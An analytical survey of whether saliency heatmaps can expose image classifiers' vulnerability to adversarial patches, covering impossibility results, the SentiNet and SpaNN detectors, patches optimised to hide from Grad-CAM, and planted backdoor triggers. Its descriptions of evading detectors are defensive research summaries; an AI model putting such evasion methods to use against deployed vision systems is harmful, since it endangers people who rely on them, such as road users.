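For anyone using heatmaps in practice, the experiments are more worrying than the theorem. The theorem proves only that failure is possible, while the experiments showed it in networks that nobody had designed to fail. But the experiments covered only particular datasets and changes to single features, and none involved patches, so they don't provide a failure rate for road signs.

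### Asking the network directly

Anyone who can run the model can simply change the pixel and look. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this works when the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the pixel. The tester tries n random values within a distance δ of the current one and reports variation if the output ever changes. A constant output never changes, so there are no false alarms and the specificity is 1. The sensitivity is

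1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε sets how large a variation counts. With L = 10, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the fraction is 0.04. Fifty queries then give a sensitivity of about 87%, and a hundred give about 98%.

Some questions about stickers involve few enough cases for this approach. A plain 5-by-5-pixel square fits on a 32-by-32 image in 28 × 28 = 784 positions, so testing a black and a white square in every position takes 1,568 runs of LISA-CNN. These runs give a complete answer for that photograph and sticker size, which no heatmap can give.

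An optimised patch is chosen from too many possibilities for any computer to test them all. Even if each of 100 pixels can be only black or white, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patches. A tester has to search selectively, as an attacker does with gradients, so failing to find a patch that fools the network does not prove that none exists.

Heatmaps may still save a tester some work. *XAudit* (2022) examines how far explanations reduce the number of queries needed to audit a model. Its worst-case results are discouraging, but in its experiments every type of explanation significantly reduced the average number of queries. This is compatible with the theorem, which doesn't rule out a heatmap being a useful hint about where to query first.

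The tester should compute the heatmap rather than rely on one from the model's provider. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) considers an auditor who receives decisions and explanations from a provider and can only check whether they are consistent with each other. When inputs have many dimensions, the auditor may need a very large number of queries to detect invented explanations, and even LISA-CNN's small images have 3,072 dimensions.

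### Gradients, Grad-CAM and simpler models

The theorem does not cover methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, but that does not show that they do any better. Suppose someone adds to the Speed Limit 45 logit a term that stays at zero until a certain pixel becomes brighter than it is now. On the current image, the term and its gradient are both zero, so the gradient and Grad-CAM maps stay the same, even though a white sticker on that pixel could now change the label.

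Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, proved a broader result that includes the gradient. They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that give the observed output. They call an explanation informative if learning it makes the remaining set less flexible, meaning less able to fit random labels.

By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. For example, f(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(5000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its gradient ranges from −4 to 6. SHAP uses the model's behaviour over a much larger area but is still uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The team expected that Integrated Gradients might behave differently but did not settle the question.

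Gradients and SHAP both become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough. For gradients, the user needs to know only that they are bounded and cannot change too fast. For SHAP, knowing a limit on the depth of the tree is enough if there are sufficient data points. Günther and colleagues also show that, when gradients are bounded, a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a guarantee that gradients change slowly within some distance of the image.

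For a patch, that distance would have to be large. A sticker that changes 100 pixel values from 0 to 1 shifts the image by √100 = 10 in Euclidean distance, so a guarantee for faint changes would not cover it. Sarpong and Commey still list certified limits on how much a heatmap can change as an open problem.

### Pointing to a useful change while staying stable

An engineer might prefer a heatmap that points to a change that would alter the label, such as darkening a particular area. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution method recourse sensitive if it points to such a change whenever one is within the user's reach. They call it robust if small changes to the input never cause abrupt changes in the attribution. They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both.

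For example, let x be how much brighter a sticker is than its surroundings, and suppose the Speed Limit 45 logit is x². An attacker wants to raise the logit by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2.

At x = −1, only darkening works, because moving to −3 raises the logit from 1 to 9 and no brighter value within reach raises it. At x = 1, only brightening works, and between −0.75 and 0.75 either direction works. A useful attribution must therefore be negative where only darkening works and positive where only brightening works. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no change even though either direction would work.

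SmoothGrad's attribution is continuous, so it has to fail somewhere. Here it is 2x, which fails at x = 0, where it is zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x², which is positive at x = −1, so an attacker who followed its sign would move x the wrong way. One could fairly object that Integrated Gradients is meant to divide up an output, not to show which way to change the input. But then the engineer can't use it for the purpose they had in mind.

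Fokkema and colleagues also give a practical example, in which a classifier accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps. Following any of these maps would have left the contrast unchanged, although darkening the background would have got the picture accepted.

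Some of the jumps that Ghorbani and colleagues found in heatmaps may be defects, but the theorem shows that a heatmap that identifies workable changes must sometimes jump. Stability alone is therefore a poor reason to trust a heatmap.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of correlated features, and neighbouring pixels are usually correlated. If two equally accurate networks rely on different pixels in a correlated pair, a single ranking that puts one pixel above the other must be wrong for one of the networks. Retraining can produce such a difference, so a manufacturer that retrains its classifier cannot assume that last year's heatmaps still apply.

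### Ways around the conflict

Fokkema and colleagues proved that a conflict exists for some models, but they did not establish how many images it affects. They expect it in most non-trivial models, because it arises wherever one direction works in one region, another works in the next, and the regions partly overlap. When the goal is to reach a preferred class, the conflict disappears if the inputs in that class form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few useful image classifiers do.

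When the two properties conflict, the team would put recourse first. One option is to report the nearest input that gets the desired answer and accept that this report will sometimes change abruptly. Images with two equally near inputs of this kind may be rare, but every image close to such an image is affected too.

They find it more promising to change what an explanation contains, for example by using more abstract features in which the model is linear. For the profile picture, "increase the squared contrast" is stable advice, although the user still has to work out how to follow it. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) instead scores features explicitly for recourse. It also flags people who could not reverse their rejection through any available change, because highlighting any feature would mislead them.

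An attribution method could also return a set of directions instead of one. In the sticker example, the set would contain both "darker" and "lighter" throughout the middle region, so the attribution would not have to pass through zero. For a real stop sign, the set might contain many patches in different places. A single heatmap cannot show these as separate alternatives because it has only one number per position.

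## Heatmaps as patch detectors, and patches that heatmaps miss

A heatmap of a clean sign is a poor guide to what a future sticker would do. Using a heatmap to find a patch already in the image is easier, because the heatmap only needs to highlight the patch. It usually does so for ordinary patches, which are not designed with heatmaps in mind. In the test by Subramanya and colleagues, such patches received about three quarters of the Grad-CAM heat.

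A bright region in a heatmap doesn't prove an attack, because the heatmap of an ordinary photograph of a dog has one too, usually on the dog. A detector therefore needs some way to distinguish a patch from an ordinary object.

### How SentiNet turns a bright region into an alarm

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, made this distinction by testing what the bright region does to other pictures. A universal patch should change the network's answer almost anywhere, while a dog's head pasted into the corner of a street scene usually shouldn't. Their detector, also called SentiNet, works in five steps:

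1. The network classifies the image. Suppose it answers "toaster".
2. A segmentation program cuts the image into pieces, and the network classifies each piece. SentiNet keeps the two most confident answers other than "toaster", for example "dog" and "sofa".
3. Grad-CAM makes a heatmap for each of the three classes. SentiNet selects the area where the toaster heat is above 15% of its maximum. It also tries versions of this area without the parts that are bright for "dog" or "sofa", since what remains is more likely to be the patch alone.
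4. SentiNet pastes the contents of the area onto 100 clean test images and counts how many of them the network now calls a toaster.
5. It pastes random noise of the same shape onto the same images and records the network's average confidence.

SentiNet uses the noise for comparison because any large region can change the network's answer simply by covering the object in the picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the region makes the network label 90 of the 100 images as toasters, while noise of the same shape leaves its average confidence at 0.8. The content of the region must be responsible, and SentiNet raises an alarm. If a large crop of a real dog makes the network label 60 images as dogs, but noise of that shape lowers its average confidence to 0.2, the crop was mainly hiding the objects in the images.

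SentiNet needs no examples of patches to set its threshold. It calculates both numbers for clean images, fits a curve along the upper edge of the resulting points, and treats points well beyond the curve as attacks.

| Network | Attack | Successful attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, everyday objects | toaster patch pasted in digitally | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, everyday objects | printed patch on video | 93.7% | 9.8% |
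| VGG-16, faces | trigger planted in the network | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, road signs | trigger planted in the network | 85.0% | 13.1% |

The pasted patch was the toaster patch by Brown and colleagues, enlarged to about a quarter of the image. It fooled the network on 338 of 400 photographs, and SentiNet caught 333 of those. To test the printed version, the team filmed a banana with and without a patch beside it. The undefended network got all 610 clean frames right and all 541 patched frames wrong. SentiNet missed about 34 of the patched frames and flagged about 60 of the clean ones. Taking a majority vote over every ten frames removed all the errors, but the test used only one patch and one banana.

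The road-sign result is the closest to the stop-sign experiment. An attacker had planted a backdoor during training, so that the network read a stop sign with a yellow flower on it as a warning sign. SentiNet detected 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean stop signs. Chou and colleagues attribute these errors to the coarse heatmap. It had only 12 by 12 cells, so the selected area often included parts of the sign unrelated to the flower. LISA-CNN's images are only 32 pixels wide, and its last layer probably gives an even coarser map.

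SentiNet might fail on the original stickers for a more basic reason. Chou and colleagues list two kinds of attack that could defeat it, patches that work only on particular images and patches in several separate pieces. When an image contained two toaster patches, SentiNet found both 97.4% of the time, but each of those patches worked on its own. The art stickers were separate pieces that the team had optimised together for a stop sign. If SentiNet pasted them onto a Yield sign, the network might not misread it as Speed Limit 45, and SentiNet would then raise no alarm. A manufacturer could use clean stop signs as the test images, but would first have to think of this particular attack.

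The detector is also slow, taking about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly for the segmentation. A car at 20 miles per hour travels about 73 feet in that time. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that this delay could be impractical for driving.

### A controlled measurement of Grad-CAM

All of SentiNet's later steps depend on Grad-CAM finding the patch. Subramanya and colleagues measured how badly Grad-CAM can fail at this. The cause of the wrong answer must lie inside the patch, so a heatmap that locates the cause must be bright there.

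For each photograph, they chose a wrong class at random and compared an ordinary patch with one of the same size that was also optimized to keep Grad-CAM heat outside it. They measured the percentage of the heatmap's total heat that fell inside the patch. A uniform heatmap would score 8.2%, the patch's share of the image area.

| Network | Heatmap | Ordinary patch: chosen class | Ordinary patch: heat | Hidden patch: chosen class | Hidden patch: heat |
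| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 99.98% | 76.26% | 77.88% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | Grad-CAM | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | Grad-CAM | 94.34% | 37.90% | 94.70% | 3.2% |
| GAIN | occlusion | not given | 80.44% | not given | 31.59% |

The VGG19 figures come from 50,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and those for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 come from 5,000. GAIN is a version of VGG19 trained with outlines of objects so that its Grad-CAM maps would highlight the right ones. It recognises the 20 classes of a smaller collection, PASCAL VOC. The extra training did not help here. Even the ordinary patch drew only 37.90% of the heat in GAIN's maps, and hiding the patch from the maps did not make the attack less successful.

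On VGG19, hiding the patch from the heatmap lowered the success rate by 22 percentage points. Most of the failures were still errors, because the network kept its original answer on only 2.95% of the photographs. When the team counted any wrong class as a success, the hidden and ordinary patches both changed the answer more than 99.9% of the time, and hiding reduced the patch's heat from 50.87% to 2.61%.

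Failed attacks can't explain much of the drop. The 6.80% average may include photographs on which the attack failed, where there was little reason to expect the chosen class's heatmap to be bright on the patch. But even if those photographs had contributed no heat, the average over the successes would be 6.80 / 0.7788, or about 8.7%, still close to what a blank map would give.

Someone inspecting the maps might notice a suspiciously dark square where the patch is, so the team tried patches that spread the heat more evenly. These patches drew 14.99% of the heat when placed in the top left corner, and produced the chosen class 83.5% of the time. The opposite corner's share rose from 1.65% to 7.57%, mostly because the shares have to add up to 100%. When the patch's share falls, every other area's share goes up. As a fraction of the heat outside the patch, the opposite corner's share rose only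 from about 7% to 9%.

### Whether the map or its reader is wrong

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not necessarily show the true cause of a prediction. This is right if "cause" means the pixels that changed the answer. But Grad-CAM calculates something narrower, and the low figures in two of the networks may be correct measurements of that narrower quantity.

ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 average their feature vectors before the final step, so the heat in a cell is that cell's positive contribution to the logit of the chosen class. With the hidden patch on DenseNet-121, about 95% of those contributions came from cells outside the patch, where the pixels were the same as in the clean photograph. The patch must therefore have changed the outer cells through their large receptive fields, lowered the logits of the competing classes, or both. A Grad-CAM map for the chosen class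 can't show that the patch caused either effect.

The scoring also counts heat in a cell just beside the patch as a miss, even though a person looking there would see the patch.

If a hidden patch works mainly by lowering the other logits, it could still produce long feature vectors like those Yu and colleagues found, but with the vectors pointing away from the original class instead of towards the new one. A map of vector lengths might then be bright where Grad-CAM is dark. This is only a guess, because Subramanya and colleagues don't report vector lengths.

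Occlusion avoids the problem of receptive fields because it changes the pixels themselves. The hidden patches, which the team had optimised only against Grad-CAM, also drew much less heat on occlusion maps. The team describes them as hidden there too, but their 31.59% share of the heat is nearly four times their share of the area, so the map still points to the patch, though less clearly. The small size of the occluding square probably explains why the method didn't do better. An 11-by-11-pixel square covers 3% of a 64-by-64-pixel patch, and the remaining 97% may be enough to keep the network's answer wrong. Covering the whole patch would undo the attack, but the user would have to know the patch's size and location.

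Heatmaps can also miss patches that nobody tried to hide. An example in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification (Supplementary Material)* shows an ordinary patch that made GAIN classify an image as a bus, yet the heatmap has no visible heat on the patch. In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) changed a few pixels in small photographs and found that the Grad-CAM heat moved towards the changed pixels in some cases and away from them in others. They show a handful of images and don't report how often each outcome occurred.

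### Whether a hidden patch still works on other images

Chou and colleagues expected attackers to try to hide patches from Grad-CAM. They argued that lowering a universal patch's heat should also weaken it, because the patch works by dominating whatever picture it is in. To test this, they made patches to fool VGG-16 while reducing their own heat, and varied the weight on each goal. They counted a patch as hidden if its overlap with the Grad-CAM region was below one half. The more they reduced a patch's heat, the less often it fooled the network. At the best balance, patches fooled the network and stayed hidden on an average of 10% of the images.

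Subramanya and colleagues report the opposite. They made one hidden patch for each of GAIN's 20 classes and tested each one on photographs they had not used to make it. Averaged over the classes, the patches produced the chosen class on 93.6% of the photographs. They received an average of 0.9% of the heat. Only the patch for "cow" did badly, producing its class on 34.3% of the photographs.

Their better-known figure of 77.88% comes from patches that were each made for a single photograph. Chou and colleagues say that SentiNet was not designed for such patches, so the figure is not part of this disagreement. Only the results for universal patches can be compared, and the two tests of these differ in several ways.

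Chou and colleagues used an ordinary VGG-16 with 1,000 classes. GAIN has 20 classes and unusual training, and its heatmaps were already unreliable. On GAIN, the ordinary universal patch for "bus" drew 0.0% of the heat and worked on 92.6% of the photographs, and the one for "potted plant" drew 1.1% and worked on 98.7%. These patches were universal even though they drew almost no heat, so the link that Chou and colleagues describe can't hold for every network. It may still hold for VGG-16. Subramanya and colleagues don't report any tests of universal patches on the ordinary ImageNet networks, where a universal patch that drew little heat would have directly contradicted that link.

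SentiNet can still catch a patch that is "hidden" in the sense of having a small share of the heat. If the heat is 0.2 everywhere on the patch and averages 0.5 elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1, the patch has only about 3% of the total heat. But the whole patch is above SentiNet's cutoff of 0.15, so SentiNet would select and test it. For six of the 20 hidden patches, however, the share rounds to 0.0%. The heat under those patches must have averaged less than 1% of the average elsewhere, which would normally put them well below the cutoff. SentiNet would then have pasted some other part of the picture onto its test images and probably raised no alarm.

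The 10% figure is an average over 40 patches at each setting. An attacker needs only one good patch, and the best of the 40 may have done much better than the average. The figure also comes from defenders attacking their own system, and a more skilful search might have found stronger patches.

Subramanya and colleagues seem to have kept their universal patches in one corner. A patch that has to work wherever someone places it, like the toaster patch, is harder to make and may also be harder to hide from a heatmap.

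Neither team ran SentiNet's full procedure on hidden patches like those of Subramanya and colleagues. Running it on an ordinary VGG-16, with patches in random positions, would settle most of the disagreement. The result might not matter much for road signs, because an attacker needs a patch that works on one sign from many distances and angles. Such a patch does not need to be universal, and the argument of Chou and colleagues depends on universality.

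### Newer detectors and their false alarms

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports that two early saliency-based defences, which masked or smoothed suspicious areas, were easy to break once the attacker took them into account. *Jujutsu* (2021) notes that such defences also flag many clean images, because ordinary objects can exceed a fixed cutoff just as patches do.

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) is designed to avoid a fixed cutoff. It adds up the activity at each position in the network's first convolutional layer, then marks the positions above 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the maximum. At each of these 20 levels, it groups neighbouring marked positions and records the number of positions, the number of groups, the average distance between positions within a group, and how much that distance varies between groups. These numbers change from level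 to level differently in a patched image than in a clean one, because a patch creates a dense cluster of strong activity. A small separate network, trained on clean and patched images, uses them to decide whether an image contains a patch.

The team compared SpaNN with three other detectors on ImageNet photographs, using patches that each covered only about 2% of the image. Half the images were patched, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

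| Detector | One patch | Two patches | Four patches | One patch that failed to fool the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% | 59.2% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% | 49.8% |
| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% | 69.0% |

Themis covers areas of strong activity one at a time and raises an alarm if the network's answer changes. It was the best detector for a single successful patch but not much better than guessing in the other columns. With two patches, covering one can leave the error in place, as with the pixels p1 and p2. If the patch never fooled the network, covering it doesn't change the answer. Jedi covers areas with unusually disordered pixels and also checks whether the answer changes. NAPGuard is an object detector trained to recognise patches by their appearance.

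Byrd Victorica and colleagues give false-alarm rates only as curves, but with equal numbers of clean and patched images, an accuracy of 96.66% means that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 6.7%. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 6.7%. SpaNN did worse at protecting object detectors from a patch that was not in its training data, where the two rates added up to about 20% on one collection of photographs and 28% on another.

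False-alarm rates like these would be a serious problem on the road, where nearly every sign is clean. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a patch. A detector that flags 4.8% of clean images, as SentiNet did with the toaster patch, would raise about 480 false alarms for each patch it found. Voting over several frames would help only where false alarms do not persist from frame to frame.

Attackers who know about SpaNN can design patches that lower its detection rate. When SpaNN's developers made such patches, the patches' success at hiding people from a detector fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate did. Chou and colleagues reported the same trade-off, and here too the developers tested their own defense, on a single collection of photographs.

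SpaNN also needs retraining for each setting. Training it on clean images only lowered its accuracy on single patches from 96.6% to 93.8% on ImageNet and from 95.7% to 84.2% on PASCAL VOC.

### What an alarm says about the cause

SpaNN can detect a patch without any information about its effect. It uses only the first layer's activity, which doesn't refer to any class, and it gives the same kind of alarm whether or not the patch fools the network. An investigator would learn that the image probably contains a patch, but not whether the patch caused the error.

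An alarm from SentiNet is better evidence. If adding the selected region to test images makes the network label most of them "toaster", and noise of the same shape does not, the region's content is enough to produce that label. Chou and colleagues also suggest replacing the region with noise in the original image to recover the correct label. If the network then outputs "banana", the region was also necessary for the error. This would help the accident investigator decide whether stickers on a sign caused the error. The evidence comes from running the network on altered images, and the heatmap is used only to find a region to try.

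Even detecting a patch this way does not explain how it works. For example, pasting the patches of Lovisotto and colleagues onto other pictures would not reveal that they worked through different internal steps. An alarm also would not identify the pattern in the patch that produces "toaster" rather than "black swan". From an alarm, we could predict that the same patch will fool the network again, but we would have to test a patch with different colours.

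## Whether reviewing heatmaps before deployment would have revealed the weakness

SentiNet and SpaNN look for a patch in an image that already contains one. An engineer who reviews a road-sign classifier before it goes into a car has the trained network, a set of clean test images and a heatmap for each, but no patch. Suppose the network labels every clean stop sign correctly and the heatmaps are bright on the word STOP. The engineer must decide whether these results justify trusting the network.

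### Pixels that are not in the picture yet

A heatmap describes only the pixels in the image, and an image of a clean sign doesn't include the stickers that cause the misreading. A network could therefore have a sensible heatmap for every clean sign and still misread signs with stickers. The impossibility theorem is a similar formal result for methods that are complete and linear.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to every tool that depends on a dataset. Such a tool can describe a network's behaviour only on features the dataset contains. They add that an engineer who already has the images may learn just as much by checking how the network labels them.

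A heatmap centred on STOP would be good evidence of resistance to patches only if resistant networks produced such heatmaps more often than vulnerable ones. GAIN is a discouraging example, because patches fooled it even though it was trained to highlight the right objects.

The argument about absent pixels is overstated for gradient maps, because gradients also describe slightly altered versions of the image. In the invented network with the 100-pixel patch, the pixels' effects add up, so the gradients on the clean image are enough to predict the attack exactly. The engineer would multiply the size of each gradient in a patch-sized area by how far that pixel can change, add up the results, and compare the total with Stop's lead. At 0.075 per pixel, the total is 7.5, which is more than the lead of 6.

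The engineer could not see this in the heatmap. Suppose Stop has the same lead of 6 in a second network, but each pixel can shift it by only 0.0375. The whole patch can then shift the lead by 3.75, which leaves Stop ahead by 2.25. A patch of this size can therefore fool only the first network, yet the two heatmaps would look identical, because software usually scales each heatmap so that its largest value gets the brightest colour. The colours show where a network is most sensitive compared with the rest of the image, but not whether it is sensitive enough to fail.

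### Maps that attackers use to place a patch

Attackers do use maps to decide where a patch should go, so some maps must contain information about the weakness. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the position of the stickers affected the attack, and they looked for weak areas before choosing a position. They let an optimiser change any part of the sign while minimising

λ × (sum of the sizes of all changes) + (error in producing the chosen class)

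where λ sets the weight of the first term. A change of a given size costs the same anywhere on the sign, so the optimiser makes its changes where they have the most effect. This gave a sparse pattern, and the team placed the stickers where the changes were concentrated. They then optimised the stickers within those areas, this time with a penalty that favours small changes to many pixels over large changes to a few.

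The sparse pattern, which resembles a heatmap, comes from running an attack. An engineer who ran this attack on LISA-CNN would have found an altered sign that the network misreads, and would have known about the weakness before looking at where the changes fell. The team also gives no success rates for stickers in other positions, so it is unclear how much the pattern helped.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) studied position on a much larger scale. To build their dataset, PatchMap, they pasted ten ready-made patches, each optimised for a different class, onto the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, in three sizes and at positions two pixels apart. They then recorded the predictions of a standard ResNet-50. Testing every combination would need about 19 billion predictions, but the paper reports between 100 and 150 million, so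 the team probably tested only a small part of them.

Any change from a correct label counted as a success. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, caused an error in at least one position on 84% of the images when optimised for "plate" and on 94% when optimised for "guitar". At 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, the figures were still 69% and 71%. Without the same test on a plain square, it is impossible to tell how much of the effect comes from the patch's pattern and how much from covering an important detail.

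Kimhi and colleagues also tried a simple way of choosing where to put the patch. A separate network marked the objects in each photograph, and they placed the patch where it covered the most area that the network had confidently marked as an object. The table shows how often the larger "plate" patch caused an error when placed this way.

| Classifier | Random position | Position on the object |
| --- | --- | --- |
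| ResNet-18 | 57% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 55% |
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 46% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 36% | 39% |

The object map doesn't depend on the classifier, so each photograph has the same map for all five classifiers, even though their error rates range from 39% to 63%. The map can help an attacker choose where on the photograph to put the patch, but it can't be used to distinguish a weak classifier from a stronger one.

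The object's location is also only a moderate guide to where a patch does the most damage. On the ordinary ResNet-50, putting the patch on the object raised the error rate by 7 percentage points over a random position, while the worst position for each image would have raised it by 45. In the team's example images, most of the worst positions were on the object, but many other positions on the object were less damaging.

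A heatmap of the classifier itself might do better, since it does depend on the network. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) chose patch positions partly from the Grad-CAM map for the correct class on the clean image, and partly from a measure of where people are least likely to notice a change. With patches covering 14% of the image, four ImageNet networks gave the attacker's chosen wrong class on 99.1% to 99.6% of the images. But the older method of Brown and colleagues reached 97.9% to 100% in the same comparison, so these figures don't show that the heatmap made the attack more successful. With patches this large, the networks misclassified almost every image, so a heatmap of the clean image could hardly have separated the safe images from the unsafe ones.

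The last row of the PatchMap table also shows that raw gradients can mislead. Adversarial training keeps the total size of the gradients small, as Lunk and colleagues explain, so an engineer who added up the gradients would probably prefer the network trained this way. Yet the patch on the object fooled it on 39% of images, compared with 46% for the ordinary ResNet-50. With a patch a quarter of the area, the figures were 14% and 21%. The patches were ready-made, so an attacker who optimised one against this network would probably fool it more often.

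### People reviewing networks with known faults

Researchers have tested heatmaps as debugging tools by giving people networks with known faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the network's labels, and heatmaps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated how likely they were to recommend selling the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

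One network was normal. Another had learned to rely on the background, a third had learned from wrong labels, and a fourth had lost the trained weights of its top layer. In a fifth condition, the photographs showed breeds the network had not learned.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
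| Learned from wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

By median rating, participants firmly rejected the networks that gave wrong labels, but they usually chose the labels rather than the heatmaps as their reason. They were less sure about the network that relied on the background, the case where heatmaps should have been most useful. Most noticed that its heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some would still have recommended it.

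The heatmaps did not cause this. In a separate test, the team trained a network on pictures of birds, always against sky, and dogs, always against bamboo. The network could then sort pictures of only sky or only bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The heatmaps from all 15 methods were similar to what the team expected from a network that used the background, with similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical.

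Adebayo and colleagues note that participants might rely less on labels in a task they know nothing about. But reviewing the stop-sign classifier would be harder than the dog task in one way. The network labels the clean signs correctly, so reviewers would see no wrong labels, the clue that participants relied on most. If the heatmaps are bright on the word STOP, they will look as expected too.

### A cue that the reviewer does not know about

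In the bird and dog test, the pictures contained the background that misled the network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied a situation closer to the engineer's in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In their motivating example, an engineer reviews a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays. The network relies on a tag that one hospital adds to its images, and nobody has told the engineer about the tag.

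To create such faults, the team trained networks on images in which one class always came with a cue (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). They then added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class. This test is similar to measuring a patch's success rate, except that the network had learned to respond to the cue during training.

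The team took clean images without the cue and measured

similarity (heatmap from the faulty network, heatmap from the normal network)

If the faulty network's heatmaps closely resemble a normal network's, they give a reviewer no reason to suspect a fault. None of the tested methods could conclusively detect the fault from clean images. The heatmaps also sometimes gave false alarms by highlighting a cue that the network did not use.

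A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, gave similar results. The team told some participants about possible cues and left the others to find any problem themselves. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, one of two other types of explanation, or only the network's predictions. No explanation helped the people who had not heard about the cues. Only one type helped those who had, and only when the cue was visible. It measures how much the network depends on a concept the user names.

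*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some types of explanation may be able to detect the cue when it is unknown. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation in that setting.

Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the heatmap on images that contain the suspected cue, for the class associated with that cue. An engineer worried about stickers would therefore need to have a picture of a stop sign with the stickers on it, and to suspect that they make the network classify the sign as Speed Limit 45.

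### Comparing heatmaps with those of normal networks

A fault might change the heatmaps of clean images too slightly for a person to notice. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, looked for such changes automatically. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting points, and collected 24 networks with some abnormality. For each picture, they calculated

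anomaly score = (average distance from this network's heatmap to the 12 normal ones) / (average distance between the normal ones)

A method counted as detecting an abnormal network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary test images was higher than every normal network's. The team also measured how well the score separated pictures that triggered a backdoor from pictures that didn't, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

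| Method | Backdoored networks detected from ordinary images | Networks with a spurious cue detected from ordinary images | Separation of pictures with and without the backdoor trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 100% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 94–99% |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 95–99% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 96–100% |
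| Caricatures | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 37–93%, depending on the layer |

A caricature is a generated picture, rather than a heatmap, and it exaggerates whatever one layer responds to in a photograph. None of the five methods detected the three networks trained without any examples of one class, although these networks could never recognise that class. The methods also failed to detect a network trained on photographs with blurred faces.

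Grad-CAM's results fit the argument about absent pixels. When the pictures contained the trigger, its heatmaps separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it detected only half of the backdoored networks from ordinary pictures. The caricatures detected all six from ordinary pictures, which is evidence against a strict version of the argument, so planting the backdoors must have changed how the networks processed pictures without a trigger.

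This kind of detection depends on comparison with normal networks that lack the fault. Yu and colleagues showed that an ordinary ResNet-50 is already vulnerable to patches, so the weakness would look normal in the comparison.

Some of the networks that Denain and Steinhardt detected most easily had been trained to resist attacks. All five methods detected both networks trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and at least three of the four trained against attacks that limit the sum of squared changes. A reviewer who treated unusual heatmaps as a warning sign would question these networks and approve the ordinary ones.

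### Planted triggers and tools that make their own images

Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label the image "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as jellybeans or wood grain, applied to the whole picture. The other four were everyday objects already in the photograph, such as a fork that made the network label the image "cicada". The small patches worked on 92% to 98% of test images and the objects on 31% to 43%.

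They started with an easy test for heatmaps, in which the patch was already in the picture. They applied 16 attribution methods to 100 such pictures, on the ResNet-50 and on a VGG-19 with the same patch backdoors. They measured how closely each heatmap matched the patch's outline and ran an edge detector for comparison. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, did somewhat better than it on average.

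This test measures something different from Denain and Steinhardt's, so its apparently worse result doesn't contradict the near-perfect separation they found. A trigger can make a heatmap unusual without being highlighted in it. A reviewer might learn from an unusual heatmap which picture to examine, but not which part of the picture caused the problem.

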